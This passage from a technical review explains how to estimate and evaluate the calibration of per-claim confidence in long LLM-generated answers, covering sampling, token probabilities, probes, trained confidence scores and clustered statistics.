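PageRank, which measures how often a random walk through the graph would visit a claim, ranked claims nearly as well as closeness but had a very large calibration error. Its values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so with 75 claims and ten answers they average about 0.01, far below the share of claims that are true. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, excludes from its calibration tests any method that gives only rankings or unscaled scores.

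The other methods rarely had an ECE below 0.1. GPT-4o got 79% of its biographical claims right, so giving every claim a confidence of 0.79 would produce a Brier score of about 0.165. The $p_e$ method had a worse Brier score, 0.19, even though it ranked the claims with an AUROC of 0.72. It beat the constant guess for the other four models on biographies but for none of the five on science and geography. The methods' confidence scores are useful for deciding which claims to check first. To use them as probabilities, an analyst needs graded claims from similar answers to learn what share is true at each score.

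Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first few answers. When claims were compared with whole answers, increasing the number of samples from one to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Yes-or-no checks may need more samples, since the consistency score's AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03 in Jiang and colleagues' tests when the number of answers increased from five to ten. A single claim's score remains imprecise even when more samples would barely change how claims are ranked. If 60% of the model's answers would support a claim, the standard error of its consistency score is 0.22 with five samples and 0.15 with ten.

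Bouchard and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring claims. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones but also about 27 of the 72 true ones, so more than half of the deleted claims were true.

### Why questions fail on small claims

The question-based methods did worst in this comparison, which Bouchard and colleagues attribute to the size of the claims. In their example, the claim is "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model's answers can vary without any of them being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one correct answer, but the question reveals it.

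The full sentence lists all five professions, so it supports a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" Questions about sentences outperformed questions about claims in most cases, although errors in sentences are generally harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues, who got better results with questions, also used larger units that could contain several claims. For the Marsh biography, a question about where she studied would work well, but "Which governments did she advise?" might have several right answers.

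IUQ looks for contradictions, so it doesn't penalize a claim merely because the answers differ. But this means it can miss invented items on an open-ended list. When asked what award Byrne had received, Llama named two architecture medals, neither of which was the award in the biography. Because a person can win several awards, the false claim still had a faithfulness of 0.72. Its low consistency score of 0.2 did flag it.

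### Repeated errors and rare truths

All of these methods fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. If it has learned that Marsh studied at Glasgow, all ten biographies may include Glasgow, and the false claim will then get a confidence of 1. Taking a hundred samples would not correct this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can break down when a model has learned more false than true information about a subject. Farquhar and colleagues target only "confabulations", errors that are arbitrary and so likely to change from one answer to the next. Asking separate questions helps in a case like Byrne's, where the mistake comes partly from the surrounding text, but not if the model gives the same wrong answer to the direct question.

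Consistency scores can also be too low for true details that the model seldom mentions. Marsh did advise the Norwegian government, but a short biography has little room for this. If two of ten samples include it and none contradict it, its consistency score is 0.2. Dividing instead by the number of samples that either support or contradict the detail would raise the score to 1, but it would do the same for an invented detail that appeared twice. Asking the same model for longer biographies might also raise the score, so a calibration result for short answers may not hold for long ones.

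Such omissions are common. In the biographies Bouchard and colleagues studied, the sampled answers together contained about three times as many distinct claims as the original answer. If the answers were all about the same length, the average distinct claim appeared in only about a third of the sampled answers. Asking a direct question about a rarely mentioned claim is a sensible second check if the question has one right answer.

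### Cost

The methods differ more in cost than in accuracy. For an answer with 25 claims, Bouchard and colleagues' formulas give these numbers of extra calls to a language model:

| Method | Settings | Extra calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole answers | 10 samples | 11 |
| Graph | 10 samples | 31 |
| Questions about claims | 1 question per claim, answered 6 times | 176 |

The graph method needs more calls because a model must split every sampled answer into claims and merge the lists. It also has about three times as many claims to compare with the answers. This took about 7.5 hours per model and dataset on one graphics processor, versus 2.5 hours for the original answer's claims alone.

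Generating the sampled answers can take far fewer tokens than checking claims against them. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the five sampled answers used an average of 1,331 tokens per topic, while having a language model check which answers supported which claims used 135,597. IUQ used 47% more tokens in total than the graph method. Bouchard and colleagues used a small NLI model for the support checks, which avoids spending language-model tokens on them. They recommend comparing claims with whole answers by default and suggest that five samples are usually enough, which would cut the extra calls from 11 to six.

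## Estimating claim confidence from the model's own signals

An analyst can also estimate confidence in a claim without sampling more answers, using signals from the model that wrote the text. These include the probability it gave each word, its reply when asked whether the claim is true, and the numbers it computed internally while writing. Using these signals generally takes less computation than sampling, but some require access that commercial providers don't offer.

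### Token probabilities

The simplest estimate of confidence in a claim is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the claim's words. This product is often too low, because a model can be uncertain about a word without being uncertain about the fact. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about what to mention next, how to phrase it, and the fact itself, of which only the last suggests an error.

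Suppose a model has written "Elin Marsh's father was a" and continues with "doctor". These are invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | Same meaning |
| physician | 0.18 | Same meaning |
| teacher | 0.12 | Contradicts it |
| keen | 0.25 | Starts a different claim, such as "a keen angler" |
| Scottish | 0.15 | Starts a different claim |

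The plain probability of "doctor" is 0.30, but only "teacher" reflects doubt about the father's job. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) keeps the words that make the same kind of claim and computes the share that agree with the chosen word:

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{same meaning}}{\text{same meaning} + \text{contradicting}} = \frac{0.30 + 0.18}{0.30 + 0.18 + 0.12} = 0.80.$$

Fadeeva and colleagues take the ten most likely words at each position, substitute each one into the text and use an NLI model to compare the result with the original. This comparison gives each word in the claim a value, except function words such as "the", which get a value of 1. The claim's confidence is the product of its words' values.

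On English biographies by four models, CCP had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product. On 100 hand-labeled claims, the figures were 0.78 and 0.67. Fadeeva and colleagues did not study calibration, and the raw scores are unlikely to be calibrated. Because CCP is a product, it falls as claims get longer, even if the extra words add little information.

CCP also depends on everything the model has already written, so invented details that fit an earlier error can receive high confidence. Fadeeva and colleagues found that claims tended to become less reliable later in an answer, yet *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* cites earlier evidence that token probabilities rise as a text goes on.

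*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) found that CCP still had the best overall AUROC in a later comparison on 16 models and four languages. The paper's method replaces the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Words that can replace each other in a sentence, such as "499" and "699" in a price, tend to have the same neighbors, so the method treats words with shared neighbors as contradictory. It then computes an entropy that is high only if the model splits its probability between contradictory words. This entropy ranks claims but is not a probability. For the claims the method flagged first, up to the point where it had found 20% of the errors, its average precision was 78%, compared with 69% for CCP.

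### Asking the model about each claim

Another option is to show the model a claim, ask whether it is true or false, and use P(true), the probability it gives to the token "True", as the confidence score. Because the reply is a single token, the probability is not split between different ways of phrasing the claim.

The analyst can show the model the claim alone or add the paragraph it came from. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared the two with three small models on three datasets. Adding context raised AUROC in seven of the nine comparisons, left it unchanged in the other two, and lowered ECE in eight. Context helps the model identify which Elin Marsh the claim is about. But if the paragraph confuses her with another hydrologist, its false claims will support each other. Showing the model only the original question and a self-contained claim avoids this problem.

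If token probabilities aren't available, the model can rate its confidence from 0 to 10. In the same comparisons, these ratings always ranked claims less well than P(true) with context, although their ECE was lower in seven of nine cases. Both exceptions were on biographies. This pattern may arise because the models gave nearly every claim a high rating, which produces a low ECE only where most claims are true. Larger models generally gave better-calibrated ratings, while model size made little difference to consistency scores.

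The methods' scores also change differently over the course of an answer. Average P(true) and ratings fell from beginning to end. Consistency scores were lowest in the middle, where the researchers suspect that sampled answers cover different details.

Asking a model for its confidence is unreliable when the model has learned the misconception behind a question. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.412 for confidence based on the model's own wording, 0.118 for rescaled token probabilities, and 0.112 for a method that questioned the model further to find contradictions.

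### Probes on internal states

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These lists, called hidden states, can contain information about a statement's truth that doesn't appear in the model's output. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to extract that information from the hidden states.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. For token $i$ with hidden state $h_i$, the probability that it belongs to an invented entity is

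$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. If the tokens in "University of Glasgow" score 0.05, 0.04 and 0.70, the entity scores 0.70 and its confidence is 0.30.

The probe has to learn which part of a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be false, so labeling every token as an error would teach the probe to flag "born" too. The probe learns from every token early in training, then mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity. It needs to give only one token in a false entity a high score, but must give every token in a true entity a low score.

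Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label entities as real or invented. On new LongFact answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe for detecting invented entities had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable adjustments to the model's weights raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but these can change what the model writes unless training penalizes the change. This version still found only about 72% of invented entities when it wrongly flagged 10% of real ones.

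Probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 worse on long ones than probes trained on long answers. Problems with the labels also affect any probe trained on them. In a test with planted errors, the labeling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also counted entities with insufficient evidence as invented, so a probe may learn to flag obscure facts as well as false ones. Labeling entities can also miss a false connection between two real ones. For example, "Marsh advised the Swedish government" is false if she advised only Norway's, even though Marsh and the Swedish government both exist.

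In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to score whole claims from token probabilities and attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They trained it on biographies written by Mistral 7B. At finding false claims in biographies, its average precision was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and 0.29 for random guessing. It also beat CCP on all seven other topics tested, including films and historical events. However, GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test claims, so part of the advantage may come from learning GPT-4o's mistakes.

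Neither study measured calibration in its main tests, though Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, checked it when selecting their probes for Gemma 3 12B. One probe locates claims and another estimates the chance that each is false. They also trained probes to judge the model's corrections and used those judgments as a training reward, at about one-ninetieth of the cost of their usual grader. The trained model, run with the probes, hallucinated 58% less than the original. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from better first drafts, and the rest depended on the model retracting or correcting claims the probes had flagged.

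Probes can also work without access to the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) passes the finished text through a separate open model and reads that model's hidden states. Its calibration error reached 0.121 on one task. A probe works only with the open model it was trained on, so switching to a different open model requires training a new probe.

### Combining signals

Consistency scores and direct questions make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them can help. With a consistency score $A$ and a rating $B$, the usual method is a weighted average:

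$$C = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B.$$

At equal weights, scores of 0.5 and 0.6 give the same result as scores of 0.2 and 0.9. *Atomic Calibration* proposes two rules that lower the confidence when the signals disagree. AdjustedAlpha changes the weight to $\alpha' = \alpha + \gamma(B - A)$, with $\gamma$ a small constant such as 0.1. Substituting this into the average gives a simpler form:

$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = C - \gamma(B-A)^2.$$

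DampedFusion multiplies the average by a factor that shrinks with disagreement, where $k$ is a small constant such as 0.02:

$$C_{\text{damped}} = C\,(1 - k|B-A|).$$

Take the true claim that Marsh advised the Norwegian government, which had a consistency score of only 0.2 because short biographies rarely mention it. Suppose the model rates it 9 out of 10. Here is the result at equal weights, with a claim on which the signals nearly agree for comparison:

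| Claim | Consistency | Rating | Average | AdjustedAlpha | DampedFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised Norway | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.501 | 0.542 |
| Signals nearly agree | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Both rules lower the confidence in this claim even though it is true. They also can't correct an error on which the signals agree.

The paper's results for Llama 3 8B on biographies were still promising:

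| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 0.100 | 0.831 |
| Rating | 0.268 | 0.711 |
| Weighted average | 0.109 | 0.844 |
| AdjustedAlpha | 0.041 | 0.852 |
| DampedFusion | 0.050 | 0.847 |

The disagreement terms probably don't explain all of the improvement in ECE. With $k = 0.02$, DampedFusion can lower a confidence score by at most 0.02, yet its ECE is 0.059 below that of the weighted average. The researchers tuned the settings on separate data, so different weights or larger constants may account for much of the gain. On the other two datasets, the new rules improved ECE by less than 0.01 or not at all. Combining two signals of the same kind, such as ratings and P(true), didn't improve calibration.

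The best weight on consistency also varies between models. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* combined consistency with token probabilities for three small models on trivia questions, and the best weight ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. An analyst therefore needs graded claims from the model under test to choose the weight.

### Training a model to score each sentence

Developers can also train a model to write its confidence after each statement. This is difficult for long answers because if nine confidence levels are well judged and one is bad, a single reward for the whole answer doesn't identify the bad one.

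Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to end each sentence with a score from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model gives each sentence a factuality score $f_i$ between 0 and 1. Apart from scaling constants and smaller terms for format and informativeness, the reward for $n$ sentences with confidences $c_i$ is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

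A confidence of 0.9 adds −0.11 to the reward if the sentence is true and −2.30 if it is false, so confident errors lower the reward sharply. The researchers used this reward with GRPO, a training method that samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer receives a single reward, so the training signal for each sentence's confidence is indirect.

They also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, but the better one has the fact-checker's scores and the worse one has random incorrect scores. Because only the scores differ, the model can't improve its result by choosing easier facts.

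To compare methods on identical text, Zhang and colleagues had each one score a fixed set of biographies. The training data had covered other subjects. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where rank correlation measures whether more accurate sentences get higher confidence:

| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ (sampling) | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Imitating correct scores only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
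| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC ranks sentences only slightly better than LUQ but is much better calibrated. LUQ had no training on graded sentences, so a fairer test of calibration would first rescale its scores using the same grades. Combining LoVeC's scores with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by about another 0.05.

One score per sentence still can't separate a true claim from a false one in the same sentence.

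### Why CURE trains in stages

Liu and Wang score individual claims instead. Their method, CURE, trains a model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence. They first tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together. With $y_i$ as the 0-or-1 verdict and $\epsilon$ as a fixed charge per claim, the joint reward was

$$r = \sum_i \bigl[y_i + 1 - (c_i - y_i)^2 - \epsilon\bigr].$$

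For any given claim, the expected reward is still highest when the stated confidence equals the claim's probability of being true, but the incentive is weak. If a claim has a 0.8 chance of being true, stating 0.95 instead of 0.8 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0225. At a confidence of 0.95, replacing a false claim with a true one raises the reward by 1.9. Differences in reward between sampled answers therefore come mostly from which claims are true. As training made more claims true, high confidence carried little risk, and about 95% of confidences ended up above 0.9.

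CURE separates the two goals:

1. **Format.** The model learns to list claims with confidences from examples that Llama 3.3 70B has corrected using VeriScore's verdicts. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning.
2. **Calibration.** DPO uses pairs of answers with the same claims. In the preferred answer, Llama 3.3 70B has corrected the confidences and the reasoning behind them.
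3. **Accuracy.** GRPO rewards each claim with $y_i - 0.6$, so a claim is worth including only if its chance of being true is above 0.6. The update skips the tokens that express confidence, which keeps this reward from directly pushing the numbers up.

On FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, accuracy rose from 77.1% for the original Llama 3.1 8B to 84.4%, ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136, and AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. The best joint version had similar accuracy (83.9%) and ECE (0.143) and a slightly better Brier score (0.188 compared with 0.195), but its AUROC was only 0.621. The main benefit of separate stages was therefore in ranking claims.

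The results on biographies were less favorable:

| Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.691 |
| Format, after examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.395 | 0.620 |
| Format, after reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
| Calibration | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.676 |

CURE training raised accuracy from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration to uniformly low confidence on a task where it was often wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original model also ranked claims slightly better than the trained one. Assigning every claim a confidence of 0.659, the trained model's accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.225, better than CURE's 0.268.

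The comparison with the original model is imperfect because that model's confidences came from token probabilities, whereas CURE outputs its confidences as text. VeriScore extracted the original model's claims, while CURE generated its own list, so differences in how answers were split into claims may also affect the results.

### Access and cost

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Cost per answer |
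|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | Probabilities of several alternative words | None | An NLI check for each alternative |
| P(true) | Probability of the token "True" | None | One short query per claim |
| Rating | Text only | None | One short query per claim |
| Probe on the writing model | Internal states | Labeled answers | Very little |
| Probe on another model | Text only, plus an open model | Labeled answers | One pass through the open model |
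| LoVeC | Weights | Fact-checked sentences and fine-tuning | A few extra tokens per sentence |
| CURE | Weights | Fact-checked claims and several rounds of training | Reasoning, a list of claims and a final rewrite |

CCP, P(true) and ratings also need a model to extract the claims. Combining signals requires the access and computation each one needs, plus graded claims to set each signal's weight.

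Estimates of how much running time CCP adds vary widely. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an increase of 3% to 8%, not counting claim extraction. Dentan and colleagues found that CCP added 46% on a GPU with settings that matched their own method's accuracy, while their method added 5.6% on a CPU. Labeling is the main expense for probes. Shelmanov and colleagues spent about $100 labeling one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts. Once trained, LoVeC was about 20 times faster than LUQ because it needed no extra samples.

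Commercial services often restrict access to token probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues could get only five alternatives per token from OpenAI. In their tests, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02. Without token probabilities, an analyst can still use ratings, consistency scores or a probe on a separate open model.

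## Computing the score from claims that come in groups

Once every claim has a confidence and a grade, an analyst can compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC with the same formulas used for a quiz. But the claims are grouped into answers, unlike quiz questions, which are separate and the same for every model. Long answers supply more claims than short ones, claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, and the set of claims depends on what each model writes.

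### Weighting by claim or by answer

Suppose a model makes 40 claims about a famous scientist, of which 36 are true, and 10 about Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist, of which 4 are true. Across all 50 claims, accuracy is 0.80. But the two answers have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.40, which average only 0.65. Calibration scores shift in the same way. If the model gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, the results are:

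| | Equal weight per claim | Equal weight per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.25 |

To get either column, the analyst gives claim $i$ a weight $w_i$. With $N$ claims in $J$ answers, the weight is $1/N$ for the first column and $1/(J n_j)$ for the second, where $n_j$ is the number of claims in the same answer. The weighted ECE is

$$\text{ECE}_w = \sum_m \Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m} w_i\,(y_i - c_i)\Bigr|.$$

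Computing ECE separately for each answer and averaging the results exaggerates the error. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, an answer with ten independent claims, each given 0.8 confidence, will have an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy by chance.

Medical researchers face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example where the treatment effect is 5 in three groups of 10 people and 1 in three groups of 100. The average effect is 1.4 per person and 3 per group. Both are correct answers to different questions. Kahan and colleagues recommend the average per patient for a hospital program meant to reduce deaths. For a program meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average per doctor may also be of interest.

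For generated text, weighting each claim equally suits a publisher who will check claims from a large batch of articles and wants to know how many will be false. Weighting each answer equally suits someone who will ask about one person and wants to know how reliable that answer is likely to be. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of guidelines for cluster-randomized trials, points out that other weights are possible. If users ask about some topics far more often than others, an analyst could weight each answer by how often users ask about its topic.

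### Ranking across answers and within them

Pooling claims also changes what AUROC measures. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to each of the 40 claims about the famous scientist and 0.4 to each of the 10 about Marsh. It is now perfectly calibrated under either weighting, and its pooled AUROC is 0.75. But AUROC within each answer is 0.5, so the confidences don't help identify which claims about Marsh are false.

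In a large evaluation, the pooled figure depends almost entirely on comparisons between claims from different answers. With 500 answers of equal length, at most one in 500 pairs of a true and a false claim comes from the same answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar gap when they sampled several responses to each mathematics or science question. For all five models and all four measures based on token probabilities, the measure was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question.

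Pooled comparisons also depend on the mix of topics. One method can have a higher AUROC than another on every topic but a lower AUROC on the pooled data. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 confidence methods on one model's 11,019 answers to four sets of questions. They found 66 comparisons in which the method with the higher AUROC on all four sets had the lower AUROC on some mixture of them, though some of those mixtures may never occur in practice.

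An analyst can avoid this by computing AUROC within each answer and averaging the results, which requires leaving out answers whose claims are all true or all false. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses an average across groups as its main result for this reason. A reader deciding which claims in a biography to check needs the within-answer average, while an editor ranking doubtful claims from many biographies needs the pooled AUROC.

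### How much information the claims carry

Because claims in the same answer often fail together, counting them as independent evidence makes the results look too precise. The standard correction is the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies to texts by the same person:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(B - 1), \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{N}{\text{design effect}}.$$

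Here $B$ is the number of claims per answer and $\rho$ is the within-answer correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers. If the number of claims varies between answers, the average is a reasonable approximation for $B$.

A test with 500 answers of 25 claims each is roughly the size of the biography test that Bouchard and colleagues ran on each model. If $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 0.2 \times 24 = 5.8$, so the 12,500 claims carry as much information as about 2,155 independent ones. If accuracy is 0.80, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.017, compared with ±0.007 if the analyst ignores the grouping.

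Adding more answers helps much more than making each one longer. Doubling the claims per answer to 50 raises the effective sample size only to about 2,315, while doubling the number of answers raises it to about 4,310. 500 answers of any length can't provide more information than 2,500 independent claims.

Correlations this high do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, giving the 2,400 responses an effective sample size of 407. The correction varies widely between tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, DROP, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H. An analyst should therefore estimate $\rho$ from the data. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and a correlation of about 0.11,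 95% intervals that ignored the correlation contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

The correlation between claims in the same answer also differs between measures. A model may get nearly everything right about famous people and much less about obscure ones, so correctness is strongly correlated within answers. If the model is also less confident about obscure people, to match its lower accuracy, the gaps between confidence and correctness may be almost uncorrelated. The design effect for accuracy therefore doesn't apply to ECE or the Brier score.

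### Resampling whole answers

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, avoids the need for a separate formula for each measure. To allow for grouping, the analyst resamples answers instead of claims:

1. Draw 500 answers at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every claim in each drawn answer, along with its confidence and grade.
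3. Compute accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC with the chosen weighting.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and take the middle 95% of the values for each measure as its interval.

If the test includes several answers about the same person, the analyst should resample people and keep each person's answers together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compared resampling groups with resampling individual pairs, using 1,200 pairs of proposals in 200 groups. Resampling groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models.

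The method is less reliable with few groups. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, Anglin found that resampling people, each with all their texts, gave intervals that contained the true value 91.7% of the time, even with an adjustment for small samples. Resampling the texts within each chosen person as well raised this to 94.7%. With only about three texts per person, the extra step made the intervals wider than necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and considers a Bayesian model with a term for each group as an alternative.

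ECE can't be negative, so random error pushes it up. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, and each answer has 25 claims with a correlation of 0.2. The expected ECE is about 0.007 with 500 answers and 0.03 with 20. Resampling adds more random error, so an ECE interval that excludes 0 doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated.

To compare two models on the same prompts, the analyst should repeatedly draw samples of prompts, keep both models' answers to each prompt, and compute the difference between the models' scores on each sample. Some prompts are hard for both models, and pairing removes much of that shared variation. If the models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by about 30%.

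Comparing many models raises the chance of a false finding. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one apparently significant difference in 19% of runs. In a real test of six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before a correction for multiple comparisons, and 3 did afterward.

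Mandujano Reyes recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate both the variation between groups and the differences between models. Mixed-effects models can give misleading averages when accuracy depends on answer length. Kahan and colleagues explain that they weight each group by the precision of its average, rather than giving equal weight to each person or each group. With many pairs of answers like the two at the start of this section and $\rho = 0.2$, the estimated accuracy would be about 0.68, compared with simple averages of 0.80 and 0.65.

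### Models that make different claims

Better statistics can't fix a comparison between models that make different claims. Suppose models A and B write the same five easy claims about each person with confidence 0.95, and 95% of them are true. Model B adds five harder claims with confidence 0.6, and 60% of those are true.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
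| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True claims per answer | 4.75 | 7.75 |

Model A has the better Brier score and model B has the better AUROC, although both are perfectly calibrated and treat their shared claims identically. The differences come entirely from B's extra claims.

Real comparisons can be even more lopsided. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the model with the highest precision on biographies, 0.374, averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. The untrained model had a precision of 0.351 and averaged 12. On another set of prompts, the same low-output model had a precision of 0.101 if answers without claims counted as 0, and 0.781 without those answers. Such answers never count toward calibration scores, because they contain no claims whose confidence could be scored.

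One remedy is to give every model the same list of claims and ask for a confidence in each. Differences in scores then reflect only the confidences. But the test no longer covers the claims each model would write on its own, and a model's confidence in a claim may depend on whether it wrote the claim. If the claims come from one model's answers, the list will also include that model's typical mistakes and omit those of the other models.

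Another remedy is to compare only claims that both models made. This preserves the models' own writing but discards everything that only one of them wrote, including many of their errors. For A and B, it would leave only the five easy claims and show no difference. Matching claims by the question they answer would keep more. If one model writes that Marsh studied in Glasgow and the other writes that she studied in Edinburgh, both claims answer where she studied. However, the two claims have different grades, so AUROC would partly reflect which mistakes each model makes.

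The least restrictive option is to score each model on its own claims and also report how much it wrote. A count of claims is easy to get but can reward padding. Factual recall measures coverage against a reference list of facts $F$ that a good answer should contain. *LongRecall* (2025) defines it as

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of facts in } F \text{ that the answer covers}}{|F|}.$$

*Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its reference list from documents retrieved for each question. Recall then depends on which documents the search finds and which facts the analyst includes. Matching claims to facts is also difficult because covering one fact may take several claims.

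Some benchmarks estimate recall without a reference list by dividing the number of supported claims by a fixed number $K$, often the median number of claims per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that $K$ is largely arbitrary and can produce a recall above 1, and reports the number of supported claims instead. F1@K combines this kind of recall with precision. Amatya and colleagues found that adding models to the comparison or removing them changed $K$ enough to move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

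Reporting recall alongside accuracy may not identify a single best model, but it shows when accuracy improves because a model writes less. For example, when Liu and Wang trained CURE with a penalty of 1.0 per claim instead of 0.6, the model became more cautious and its recall fell.

### What to report

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Unit | Claim, sentence or whole answer, and the extractor used |
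| Grader | How often it accepts true claims and false claims, and how it treats inconclusive ones |
| Weighting | Per claim or per answer, chosen before seeing the results |
| Interval | 95% intervals from resampling whole answers, with the number of answers |
| Accuracy | The share of claims that are true, under the same weighting |
| ECE | The value and the choice of bins |
| Brier score | The value and the score of a constant guess at the overall accuracy |
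| AUROC | Both the pooled value and the average within answers |
| Number of claims | The average per answer, the number of answers with none, and factual recall if a reference list exists |

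## Using claim confidence to decide what to keep

A practical way to test claim confidences is to edit the text based on them and examine the result. An editor can flag a doubtful claim for the reader, check it, make it vaguer or delete it. Flagging leaves errors in place, and checking takes time. Deleting is quick, but it also removes every true claim that had low confidence.

Here is an invented answer about Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist. A filter keeps only the claims with a confidence above a threshold:

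| Claim | Confidence | Fact | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Dundee in 1931 | 0.95 | True | Keep | Keep |
| Her first book came out in 1964 | 0.90 | True | Keep | Keep |
| Norway adopted her recommendations in 1975 | 0.85 | True | Keep | Keep |
| She advised the Norwegian government on dam safety | 0.70 | True | Keep | Delete |
| She studied at the University of Glasgow | 0.60 | False | Keep | Delete |
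| She died in 1998 | 0.30 | False | Delete | Delete |

The lower threshold raises accuracy from 0.67 to 0.80 without losing a true claim. The higher threshold removes the remaining error but also a true claim. If a reference list has eight facts about Marsh and each true claim covers one, losing that claim lowers factual recall from 0.50 to 0.38. An editor who checked the three least certain claims instead of deleting them would find both errors and keep the true claim. Real filters can be much more wasteful. In a test by Bouchard and colleagues, more than half of the deleted claims were true.

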